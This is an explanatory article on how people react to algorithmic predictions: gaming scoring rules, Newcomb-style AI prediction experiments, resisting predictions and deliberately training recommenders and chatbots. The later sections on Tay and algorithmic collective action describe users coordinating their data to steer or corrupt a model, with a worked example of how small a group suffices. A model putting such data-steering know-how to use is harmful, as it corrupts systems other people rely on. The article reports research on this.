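Suppose applicants in the same test weigh effort 2.25 times as heavily as the prize, the default factor in Lv and colleagues' work. They will then raise their scores by at most 4.4 points instead of ten. An institution that still sets the mark at 60 rejects about 56 qualified people, while a mark of 54.4 would sort everyone correctly. Lv and colleagues call this over-defense, because the rule guards against gaming that never happens. Under-defense occurs when people change their features more than the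 institution expected.

In simulations on six datasets, classifiers trained to expect rational gaming were 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate when people followed psychological biases. In the biased populations, a classifier trained on the new model was 9 to 13 points more accurate than those classifiers. Part of that advantage comes from giving the simulated people the kinds of bias the new classifier was designed to expect. Real applicants may make other mistakes, like the ones Ebrahimi and colleagues saw with the résumé.

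### Asking a chatbot what to do

An applicant who doesn't know the rule can ask a chatbot to guess it. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated five settings, each with 1,000 people who followed advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, all now older OpenAI models. The chatbots received a description of the decision and the person, but not the rule, and suggested how much effort to put into each feature. The researchers compared the results with what would happen if someone knew the rule and responded to it in the best way.

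| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 27.3 | 21.2 | 16.0 | 31.2 |
| Law school | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Personal income | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Public assistance | 21.5 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 17.9 |
| Loan approval | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The figures are average gains on a 100-point score. Chatbots could produce larger gains than the best response because the best response also accounts for effort, and chatbots sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. In most settings, the chatbots' guesses were good enough that keeping the rule secret would have given an institution little protection.

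Loans were the exception. The bank's rule gave higher scores to people with more real estate loans, so the best response put most of its effort into adding them. GPT-5 instead gave common-sense advice to reduce debt, use less of the available credit and earn more. This advice barely changed the score. But when Xie and colleagues calculated the true chance of repayment with a more complex model than the bank's, the advice raised that chance by 9.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the best response. When they instead assumed that the bank's own rule gave the true chance, the advice slightly lowered it.

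Institutions don't always want improvement, either. In the public assistance setting, people qualify by being poor, and all three chatbots advised them to reduce their income.

The simulations suggest that even if a whole applicant pool consulted the same chatbot, applicants' features would shift in different ways, which could change their rankings. The chatbots gave different advice to people with different profiles, and generally recommended spreading effort over more features than the best response did. However, all the simulated people followed the advice exactly, whereas real applicants would presumably ignore the parts that involved going back to school.

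### Whether to explain the rule

Lakhiwal told the University of Georgia that employers have traditionally kept their criteria secret because they expect applicants to game anything they learn. By contrast, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, recommend "radical transparency" about what an AI evaluates and regular audits to check whether applicants are becoming more alike.

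In 2021, Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues formalized this dispute in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They defined the price of opacity as an institution's error when people must estimate a hidden rule, minus its error when they know the rule. If the price is positive, the institution should disclose the rule. The test with a thousand applicants shows how the price can be positive or negative. The table gives the number of wrong decisions when everyone knows the pass mark and when everyone's guess is off by five points.

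| Pass mark | Everyone knows it | Everyone guesses 5 too low | Everyone guesses 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, which ignores gaming | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 60, which allows for gaming | 0 | 100 | 50 |

A cutoff of 50 works better if it is secret, because unqualified people who know it can reach it, but a cutoff of 60 works only if qualified people know they have to reach it. If qualified people think the cutoff is 55, they stop there and fail, and if they think it is 65, those who start below 55 give up. So the employers' argument holds for a rule fitted to past data with no allowance for gaming, while the case for disclosure is strongest for a rule designed to account for gaming. An institution that changes its policy on secrecy should usually change its cutoff too.

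The argument also depends on how much an institution discloses. When participants in Nairobi saw an exact formula and had a calculator, the error of ordinary rules rose by 23%. Lakhiwal and colleagues told applicants which kinds of evidence and qualities mattered, but not how much each counted. Someone who knows that teamwork matters can choose a true story about teamwork, but can't work out that mentioning it a fourth time adds two points. The applicants who received this explanation also knew that the software examined facial expressions, but they still scored no higher on affinity than people with a human evaluator.

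Applicants in that experiment had little chance to learn to game the criteria, however, because they had 90 seconds to prepare each answer and could not practice or trade tips. If a large employer published the same criteria, coaching companies would soon sell lists of keywords. Criteria that are easy to fake are therefore riskier to publish than criteria that require real ability, such as solving a problem live.

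The interview experiments measured what applicants did and how raters judged them, while the Kenyan experiment measured whether predictions were correct. Most evidence on interview accuracy comes from human interviewers. According to Lakhiwal and colleagues, Ute-Christine Klehe and others found in 2008 that telling candidates what a structured interview assessed improved their performance without reducing the interview's predictive power. An employer could test its own software by explaining the criteria to a random half of its applicants and comparing how well the scores predicted later work in each group. It would have to hire some people with low scores to make a proper comparison.

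Telling applicants only that an AI will assess them is probably the worst option for an employer worried about distorted answers, since that alone led applicants to present themselves as analytical and to embellish. Some laws require no more than this. Goergen and colleagues cite transparency rules for AI assessment in Illinois, New York City and the European Union, and note that the European rules also cover how a system reaches its decisions.

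A poor explanation could be little better than none. Lakhiwal and colleagues cite work by Massimiliano Ostinelli and others in which the mere prospect of an explanation gave people the illusion that they understood an algorithm. In the college experiment, most people who saw unequal weights misjudged what to do, although the chart was complete and truthful. For many applicants, a plain statement such as "the interview counts for more than everything else combined" might be more useful than the exact weights.

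Another kind of disclosure is telling people their own scores. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who learned their algorithmic scores then behaved more in line with them, even when the scores were wrong.

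## Acting as the AI is thought to have predicted

Job applicants who guess at a scoring rule can still influence their scores, but people also respond to predictions they can no longer influence. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes experiments in which many people gave up a guaranteed dollar after hearing that an AI had predicted their choice.

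Participants saw two boxes, A and B, and could take both or only Box B. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told them that Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction when they chose, but they knew that their choice could no longer change what was in Box B.

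This is a small version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. The usual version has $1,000 in one box and either $1 million or nothing in the other. Philosophers use "one-boxing" to mean taking only the uncertain box and "two-boxing" to mean taking both.

### The case for two boxes and the case for one

| | AI predicted only Box B | AI predicted both boxes |
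|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The causal argument for taking both boxes has three premises. First, a person's choice has no effect on what is already in Box B. Second, taking both boxes pays $1 more, whatever Box B holds. Third, a person should take the option that pays more in every situation they might be in, if their choice doesn't affect which situation that is. It follows that everyone should take both boxes, however accurate the AI is.

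The evidential argument for taking one box also has three premises. The AI is right with some probability p, whichever choice a person makes. That probability still applies to a particular person after she considers everything she knows about herself and the AI. And she should value each option by the average payoff she can expect if she turns out to take it. One-boxing is then worth 3p dollars, because Box B is full whenever the AI correctly predicted one-boxing. Two-boxing is worth 1 + 3(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, dollars, because Box B is full only when the AI was wrong. One-boxing is better if 3p is greater than 4 − 3p, which means p must be above two thirds.

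| Accuracy of the AI | Expected from one box | Expected from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 62.5% | $1.88 | $2.13 |
| 66.7% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 80% | $2.40 | $1.60 |
| 100% | $3.00 | $1.00 |

In general, if the sure amount is S and the uncertain amount is L, the break-even accuracy is (L + S)/(2L). With the usual $1,000 and $1 million, this is 50.05%, so the two arguments conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

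Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. Supporters of one-boxing point out that one-boxers earn more on average if the predictor is accurate. Supporters of two-boxing reply that one-boxers do better only because their boxes were already fuller, and that each of them could have had another dollar. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) favors two-boxing for any predictor that people could build today. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts. Someone who couldn't tell whether they were the person or the simulation would have a causal reason to take one box, since the simulation's choice does determine what goes into that box.

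The evidential argument also fails if people know too much about the predictor. Neal discusses a story by Christopher Viger and others in which a philosophy student plays the game on stage. She knows that the predictor asked only whether she studied philosophy, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out that the uncertain box is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so even evidential reasoning favors taking both. An institution that disclosed both its rule and a person's features would remove this reason to act as predicted.

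Announcing a predictor's accuracy could change people's behavior enough to make the announcement false. If people who hear "70%" behave so that the best possible predictor is right 65% of the time, and people who hear "65%" lower its accuracy to 60%, then 50% may be the only figure that stays true once announced. Neal thinks there is probably a figure above the break-even point that would also stay true. People who trust the predictor less may take both boxes more often, but there is little reason to think this makes them harder to predict.

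### What people chose

Naito and Shirado compared the AI with a random device, such as a spinning wheel, that filled Box B without predicting anything. With the random device, neither argument gives any reason to leave the dollar behind.

| What determined Box B | People | Took only Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: random wheel | 100 | 26% |
| Study 1: AI | 100 | 41% |
| Study 2: random generator | about 150 | 15.3% |
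| Study 2: random generator, after ten trial draws | about 150 | 15.3% |
| Study 2: AI | about 150 | 45% |
| Study 2: AI, after a chat | about 150 | 42% |

The chat consisted of eight exchanges with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to ask about a recent purchase and attitudes to risk, make people feel understood, and end by claiming to know what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference, so the word "AI" seems to have been enough to change people's behavior.

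Across both studies, the odds of one-boxing (the number of one-boxers divided by the number of two-boxers) were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with the random device (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The ratio was about 2 in the first study and about 4.3 in the second. Most of the difference between the studies comes from the random-device groups, since the share of one-boxers was similar in all three AI groups.

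Not every one-boxer in the AI groups was responding to a prediction. Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority, but in the random groups, where nothing was predicting them, 15% to 26% of participants also took only Box B. The AI raised that share by 15 to 30 percentage points.

The estimated loss of earnings needs the same correction. Naito and Shirado estimate that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, compared with a group in which everyone takes both boxes. The lower figure assumes that Box B always held $3, so one-boxers got $3 instead of $4. The higher figure assumes that it was always empty, so they got nothing instead of $1. By the same measure, the random groups lost 4.5% to 18%.

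Hearing about the AI also made people harder to predict. Guessing that each person in the second study would take both boxes would have been right about 85% of the time in the random groups but only 56% in the AI groups.

In the third study, 303 people read three scenarios with no money at stake. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether the participant will interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company then offers an interview, and turning it down corresponds to one-boxing. The other scenarios involved a mobile data coupon and a task on a freelancing site. People one-boxed in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when human experts did. The larger effect of the experts (odds ratio 1.67, p = 0.032) suggests that people respond to being predicted in general, and that some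 trust AI less than they trust human experts.

Some participants' explanations suggest a simpler, causal reason for their choices: they thought behaving well could still influence the AI's decision. One expected that the AI "will screen me out" for applying to both tasks, although the scenario stated that the decision was already final.

### Whether belief in the AI explains the choices

Naito and Shirado call their explanation predictive binding. They propose that people believe the AI has foreseen what they intend to do, and then treat their own action as carrying out that intention. Because the prediction and the action seem linked, people see only two possible outcomes, one box with $3 in it or two boxes with $1 in total.

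The experiments used no real predictor. In the first study, the program always "predicted" one-boxing, so Box B was always full, and two-boxers got $4 while one-boxers got $3. The usual claim that one-boxers end up richer was therefore false for these participants, although they couldn't know that. The results show how people act when they believe in a predictor, and a demonstrably accurate one might have a stronger effect.

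After choosing, participants in the second study estimated how many times out of 100 the AI would predict the choice they had made. The average estimate was 62.1 without the chat and 62.9 with it, compared with about 50 for the random device. People believed the AI had some skill, but the average estimate was below the break-even point of 66.7. For someone who thinks the AI is right 62.5% of the time, even the evidential argument favors taking both boxes, by about 25 cents.

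Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, while Neal expected many people to take one. These participants estimated the accuracy at only slightly above 60%, and more than 40% of them took one box, even though their payoffs favored one-boxing much less than Nozick's did.

If people had followed the evidential argument, one-boxers should have rated the AI as more accurate than two-boxers did. The difference wasn't statistically significant in either AI group (p = 0.080 and p = 0.634). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people were asked only how accurate the AI was for the choice they had made. The evidential argument also requires an estimate of its accuracy for the other choice, and favors one-boxing with these payoffs if the two accuracies add up to more than 133%. Two people who both answered 62 could have different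 estimates for the other choice, and so reasonably choose differently.

Naito and Shirado attribute the remaining difference to how strongly people link their intentions with their actions, but they had to infer this from people's choices. They fitted a statistical model in which each person reasons either causally or evidentially. The estimated share of evidential reasoning was 68% in the AI groups and 44% in the random groups, with wide margins of error and an 83% probability that the share was really higher in the AI groups. They acknowledge that this isn't decisive, so while the AI clearly changed what people chose, it is less clear that it changed how they reasoned.

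One-boxing may also have appealed to people as a gamble, since those who reported taking more risks were more likely to one-box. Beliefs about free will and determinism made no detectable difference to people's choices.

Neal describes a 1992 experiment that suggests another explanation. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their previous answers. One box held 20 points for certain, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. The psychologists claimed that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of two-boxers. On those figures, one-boxing would yield an average of 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. In the experiment, 65% of participants took one box.

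The program didn't exist, and the amounts at stake were around a dollar. Shafir and Tversky had found that some people cooperate when they don't know their partner's choice, but wouldn't if they knew it, whichever choice it was. They suggested that some one-boxers similarly would take both boxes if they knew whether Box B was full or empty, but don't think through the two cases while they are uncertain. Naito and Shirado didn't test this by asking people what they would do in each case.

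Shafir and Tversky's participants were fairly predictable after the fact. A simple rule applied to their previous answers would have been right about 70% of the time, although that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

### Learning from an empty box

In Naito and Shirado's fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. In the group with two-boxing predictions, the share of people who two-boxed rose from 48.5% to 69.3% over the five rounds. In the other group, the share who one-boxed stayed about the same.

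Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling dynamic, and in one sense it was. The prediction left Box B empty, which gave people a reason to take both boxes, much as a bank's prediction of default can raise a borrower's interest rate and cause the default. But people could respond this way without any faith in the AI. Someone who takes only Box B and repeatedly finds it empty will probably start taking the guaranteed dollar, whatever determined the box's contents.

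One-boxing did not become more common in the group where the AI always predicted it, although it should have if people had been conforming to the predictions. Learning may have offset a tendency to conform, because these participants could also work out that taking both boxes would have paid $4. In the group where the AI predicted two-boxing, people's estimates of its accuracy rose by about one point per round while one-boxing became rarer. Trusting a skilled predictor more would be a reason to take one box, so these two trends make more sense together if people had noticed that this AI always predicted the same thing.

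The experiment would need a third group to measure how much of the change was ordinary learning. This group would play with a random device that had undisclosed odds and happened to leave Box B empty every time. Naito and Shirado left out a random group, partly because they couldn't make such a device behave consistently without deceiving people.

About 31% of people in the two-boxing group still took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in the random groups of the second study. This could mean that some people keep believing in the AI after repeated failures. But the bonus was the average of the five rounds, so giving up the guaranteed dollar in one round cost only 20 cents, and some people may have thought that a small risk.

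### Choosing against a prediction

Some participants who took only Box B were trying to defy the AI. One expected the AI to predict a careful choice, "so I did the opposite." But if the AI had predicted the careful choice of taking both boxes, Box B was empty, and a participant who took only that box earned nothing.

Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel their freedom is threatened experience reactance, an unpleasant state that pushes them to reassert that freedom, often by doing the opposite of what the threat seems to demand. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested whether a personal prediction has this effect.

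In one experiment, 754 people divided 200 points, worth £2, between themselves and a stranger. An AI trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments used facts such as age, gender and income to predict whether each person would give 0 to 50, 51 to 100 or 101 to 200 points. Some people saw the AI's prediction about them before they decided, and others learned only that the AI existed. For a third group, a person who regularly used AI tools had tried out the AI and decided whether participants should see its predictions.

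| What people saw before deciding | Average share given |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 35.8% |
| A prediction | 31.5% |
| A prediction that a human tester had approved | 31.7% |
| No prediction, because a human tester had rejected the AI | 29.1% |

People who saw a prediction gave about four percentage points less than people who saw none. But people whose prediction a tester had withheld gave the least on average, so seeing a prediction can't fully explain the lower giving. Gorny and colleagues suggest that these people gave less because they resented the tester's decision. The group was small, and its average didn't differ significantly from that of the people who saw an approved prediction.

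People can also give less without defying the AI. A person who planned to give 100 points, sees a prediction of 51 to 100 and gives 70 has still done what the AI predicted. On average, gifts fell short of the predicted range by 4.3 percentage points among people who saw the AI's prediction and by 2.9 among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people with above-average scores on a reactance questionnaire, seeing the prediction had a detectable effect, pushing gifts a further 3.6 percentage points below the range. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of fewer than half the participants, so it needs repeating.

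People who gave less than predicted also kept more for themselves, so it is hard to tell whether they were defying the AI or using its prediction as an excuse to be selfish. In a stricter test, people would lose money by proving the AI wrong.

The AI was also not very accurate. It correctly predicted about 62% of past decisions, which Gorny and colleagues described to participants as 85.1% better than guessing at random. But about 70% of those decisions were in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been more accurate. Gorny and colleagues argue that more accurate and more specific predictions would provoke stronger reactions.

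One model of why someone might defy a correct prediction assumes that people like to believe they have free will, and that doing exactly what someone predicted is evidence against it. Moving slightly away from their preferred choice leaves people very little worse off and restores some of that belief, so everyone moves at least a little. Higher stakes should reduce the effect. If the loss from moving away grows with the square of the distance and the sense of freedom grows in proportion to the distance, doubling the loss at every distance halves how far people move.

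Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which Hannah and others had people choose between pairs of card designs, then told them that a personality test had predicted their next choices. People who heard that the test was moderately or highly accurate went against its predictions more often than people who heard that its accuracy was low. Greater accuracy strengthens the case for acting as predicted in Newcomb's problem, but it had the opposite effect in this experiment, perhaps because participants received the same pay whatever they chose.

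### What decides between conforming and defying

People cannot reliably defy a prediction they cannot see. The evidential argument also applies only while the prediction is hidden. If Box B were transparent, most supporters of both arguments would take both boxes, whether it was full or empty. Someone determined to prove the AI wrong could take both boxes when Box B was full and only Box B when it was empty. No prediction about such a person could be right, but they would give up a dollar each time the box was empty.

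People don't always defy a prediction they are shown. Bauer and Gill's participants shifted their behavior toward their algorithmic scores. A score may feel like information about oneself, while "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points" sounds more like an order. Wording does seem to matter. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study in which consumers felt less threatened when their choices were called "consistent" than when they were called "predictable."

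Incentives could also explain much of the difference in the experiments' results. Participants in the box experiments thought that matching a one-boxing prediction would earn them $3. Those choosing card designs lost nothing by acting against the test's prediction, and those dividing points gained by giving less than predicted. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of incentives. A researcher could isolate it by showing everyone the same kind of prediction and randomly varying whether people earn more by fulfilling it or by proving it wrong.

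People may also care whose interest a prediction serves. The evidence comes from studies of restrictions and advice, which only partly resemble predictions. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Individual Differences in Control-Averse Behavior*, participants resisted another person's restriction on their choices more if they took it as a sign of distrust (correlation 0.60), and less if they understood the reason for the request (−0.66). *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) reports four studies of recommendations from experts and software, in which unsolicited advice produced a backlash when it contradicted people's first impressions. Likewise, an employee who sees a prediction that she will resign might react differently depending on whether her manager uses it to offer her better hours or to deny her training.

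Spangenberg and Greenwald, in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, reviewed research showing that people often become more likely to do something after someone asks them to predict whether they will. The effect was moderate in size, and participants seemed to be acting more in line with their principles. A wearable assistant meant to help its owner put the phone away might therefore do better to ask in the morning whether the owner expects to get distracted than to announce that the owner will.

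## Behaving so as to teach the AI

In the box experiments, people responded to predictions that were already final. Many predictors keep learning, though, so what a person does today can affect later predictions. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) quotes a listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar ones. The listener was teaching the system, and cared less about how it recorded their reaction to one song than about what it would play afterward.

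A job applicant who games a hiring rule wants a high score whether or not she deserves it. The listener, by contrast, wanted the music service to predict their taste accurately, since they would have to hear whatever it played next. They falsely indicated that they enjoyed the song so that the service would learn what kind of music they like. But people who teach a system don't always want it to predict them accurately. They may want it to promote a friend's band or to treat strangers fairly.

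### Naive and forward-looking users

In the model that Cen and colleagues use, a person sees a series of items, such as songs or videos, and responds to each one. Their enjoyment depends on both the item and the response. A naive user picks the response they enjoy most now. A forward-looking user behaves in the way they expect to bring the most total enjoyment over the whole series, given how they believe the system chooses later items. The system's method of choosing affects this decision only through the user's beliefs about it, which may be wrong.

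One of their examples is a viewer who enjoys cat videos but doesn't want a feed full of them. Suppose watching the current video is worth 1 to her and skipping it is worth 0. She believes that if she watches, every later video will be about cats and worth only 0.4, because she will tire of them. If she skips, she expects a mixture worth 0.6 per video. With n videos to come, watching is worth 1 + 0.4n and skipping is worth 0.6n, so she skips if n is greater than 5. If she believes that the platform counts only likes, she can watch the video without clicking "like" and lose nothing.

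A naive user would behave the same way regardless of what she believed about the algorithm or how many videos were left. Researchers can therefore look for forward-looking behavior by changing people's beliefs about the algorithm or the number of videos left.

### Liking songs for the algorithm

Cen and colleagues did both with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed the behavior of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Everyone had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random throughout, so differences between the groups could come only from what the researchers had told them.

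Before the second session, some people read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. On average, they liked or disliked 2.9 more songs than people who received no information. Others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and they liked or disliked 3.0 fewer songs than the uninformed group. The first group averaged 11.7 songs and the second 6.4, a ratio of about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9.

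People could also have taught the algorithm by lingering on songs they liked and quickly leaving the rest. Listening times varied somewhat more in the group told about listening time, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers also varied what people stood to gain. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, which gave them a reason to consider how their choices would affect those recommendations. The other half thought the study was about what music people like in general.

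| Behavior in the second session | Difference when people expected recommendations |
|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 3.6 more |
| Songs skipped within five seconds | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player | 6.9 more |
| Average listening time per song | roughly a fifth shorter |

These people seem to have given up some listening to get through more songs and rate them. The promise of recommendations led frequent users of music services to like or dislike 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more among infrequent users. Frequent users probably had more to gain from good recommendations, or more practice at getting them.

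The obvious objection is experimenter demand, people's tendency to do what they think a researcher wants. "The algorithm pays attention to likes" can easily sound like a request for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations didn't suggest any particular behavior, and that nobody saw both versions of the study's description. They also point out that people changed behavior the instructions hadn't mentioned, such as pausing songs or jumping ahead in them. Finally, they argue that a wish to please the researchers should have affected younger and older people alike, but younger people responded to the promise mainly by skipping and older people mainly by clicking. This last argument is weaker because only the difference in skipping was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

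If people adapted to the algorithm to get better recommendations, as in the forward-looking model, information about how it worked should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. They suggest that experience with other services led people who wanted good recommendations to rely on likes, whatever they had read. But people may also have treated the information as an instruction, so the effect of promising recommendations is better evidence of teaching than the larger gap between 11.7 and 6.4, although the promise may also have made the task more interesting.

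After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them on real platforms. About 47% described changing their behavior to affect later recommendations, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, since the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behavior, and participants had just spent ten minutes rating songs for an algorithm. The 47% includes hiding as well as teaching.

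The answers are more useful as descriptions of what people do. One person didn't give a thumbs-up to a song they liked if it was the only one they liked by that artist. Another left a playlist running for a day or two to get more recommendations in the same genre.

### Giving up money to train a fair AI

People also teach systems they will never use. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants were more likely to reject unfair offers if they knew their choices would train an AI to make proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the Washington University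 in St. Louis article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes two experiments of this kind. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers counted offers below $4 as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. The second experiment added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other participants would meet.

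The paper shows acceptance rates in charts without listing them, but the size of the differences follows from its test statistics.

| Group, compared with people who heard nothing about training | Reduction in acceptance of unfair offers (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| First experiment, training an AI they would meet | about 0.36 |
| Second experiment, training an AI they would meet | about 0.62 |
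| Second experiment, training an AI only others would meet | about 0.69 |

In the second experiment, the two training groups did not differ significantly. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person also made no detectable difference, so people weren't simply punishing the AI.

Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, an expected loss of about 0.6 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to reject unfair offers if more money were at stake.

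People in the first experiment could have rejected offers because they hoped for better ones later, but that doesn't explain why people did the same when only others would meet the AI. Treiman and colleagues suggest that those people may have expected others to train a fair AI for them in return. However, TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version in which nobody in the study would meet the trained AI, and the results were much the same. If so, neither personal gain nor concern for the AI's later partners can fully explain the rejections.

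A simpler possibility is that people felt watched. In the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the AI would learn from their choice, and the comparison group saw neither. People often behave more fairly in front of an audience. A comparison group that saw the same picture, but was told that the recordings would be checked only for technical errors, would help separate the two explanations.

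Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggested to WashU that participants may not have thought about the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this by having people train an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. People still rejected unfair offers, even though those who would later make offers to this AI could earn the most by accepting every low one. Accepting would give them money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later.

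Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. The result counts against calculated self-interest, but someone could think carefully, decide that an AI should insist on fair treatment, and reject the same offers.

The change in behavior outlasted the training. When the researchers in the 2024 studies invited people back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept behaving as they had during training. Treiman and colleagues think the behavior had become a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. Either way, a developer can't count on ordinary behavior returning after announcing that training is over.

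Many people ignore the notice, so they will not change their behavior. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, participants could agree to AI training and could choose whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who didn't know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Since participants chose whether to read, some of this difference may come from the kind of person who reads such notices. A longer notice didn't noticeably change reading time or behavior.

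### Teaching as a group

One person's behavior has little effect on a model trained on data from millions of people, but a group can have a large effect. Treiman and colleagues recount the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and that learned from conversations with Twitter users. Users deliberately taught it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and it went offline within 16 hours.

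When users coordinate changes to their data to steer a model, researchers call it algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Hardt and others with formalizing the idea. A small group can succeed because it only has to outnumber the other users whose data resemble its own.

Suppose a music service has a million listeners, and its model predicts that each listener will do what most people with the same listening history did. A thousand listeners have played an obscure recording from 1962. Of these, 100 like a certain new singer and 900 don't. If another 801 listeners play the recording and then like the singer, 901 of the people who played it will like the singer and 900 won't. The service will then recommend the singer to everyone who plays the recording, although the 801 make up only 0.08% of all listeners.

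In general, the group needs more than m × d members, where m is the number of other people who have the chosen feature, and d is the fraction of them with the most common outcome minus the fraction with the outcome the group wants. In the example, m is 1,000 and d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the group chose a hit song that 400,000 other people had played, and d were the same, it would need more than 320,000 members.

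Choosing a rare feature makes the group's task easier but limits how many people it can affect, because few people play the 1962 recording. This matters less if members can display the feature themselves. Freelancers who all put the same unusual phrase in their profiles only need the model to respond to profiles that contain it. Real models generalize between similar cases instead of treating each listening history separately, which could weaken the group's influence or spread it further.

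Groups can also interfere with each other. Suppose 2,000 fans of another singer choose the same recording and the service has room for only one recommendation. The first group would have succeeded on its own but now loses. In experiments on language classification and recommendation, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases in which a group's success rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was active. It also found that groups could help each other without meaning to.

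*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups that try to make a classifier associate altered features with outcomes they choose. The results depend on the groups' sizes and how far their aims agree. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) that real campaigns tend to be fragmented, and they derive limits on a group's influence that the group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

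These calculations assume that members follow the plan, but each member has a reason to leave the work to others. If the singer has 5,000 fans, any one of them can do nothing and still enjoy the singer's success. The ultimatum experiments suggest that some people will contribute anyway, at least when it costs them less than a cent. But the fans would have to follow a group's instructions for weeks and listen to a 1962 recording they may not like, which is a much greater burden.

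### When a lesson looks like a preference

A platform can misjudge its own changes if it assumes that every response shows what the user prefers. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tests a new recommendation algorithm and sees users clicking "like" more often. The company would normally conclude that users prefer the new recommendations, when they may like them less and be clicking more to steer the algorithm toward something else.

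The viewer who skips cat videos presents the same problem on a smaller scale. If the platform infers that she dislikes them, it will wrongly predict that she would skip one in a private browser window, where watching doesn't affect her feed. But the skip is a better guide to what to show her next than watching would have been, because she wants a mixture of videos.

Teaching the algorithm helps her only if she is right about how it works. With ten more videos to come, she expects a total of 6 if she skips and 5 if she watches. If the platform would have shown her the mixture either way, watching would have been worth 7. By skipping, she gives up a video she would have enjoyed, and the platform may stop showing her cat videos altogether. Such responses are more informative when the user and the developer agree on what they mean, as with a button labeled "show me less of this." Cen and colleagues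 didn't test whether people who taught the algorithm ended up with music they liked better.

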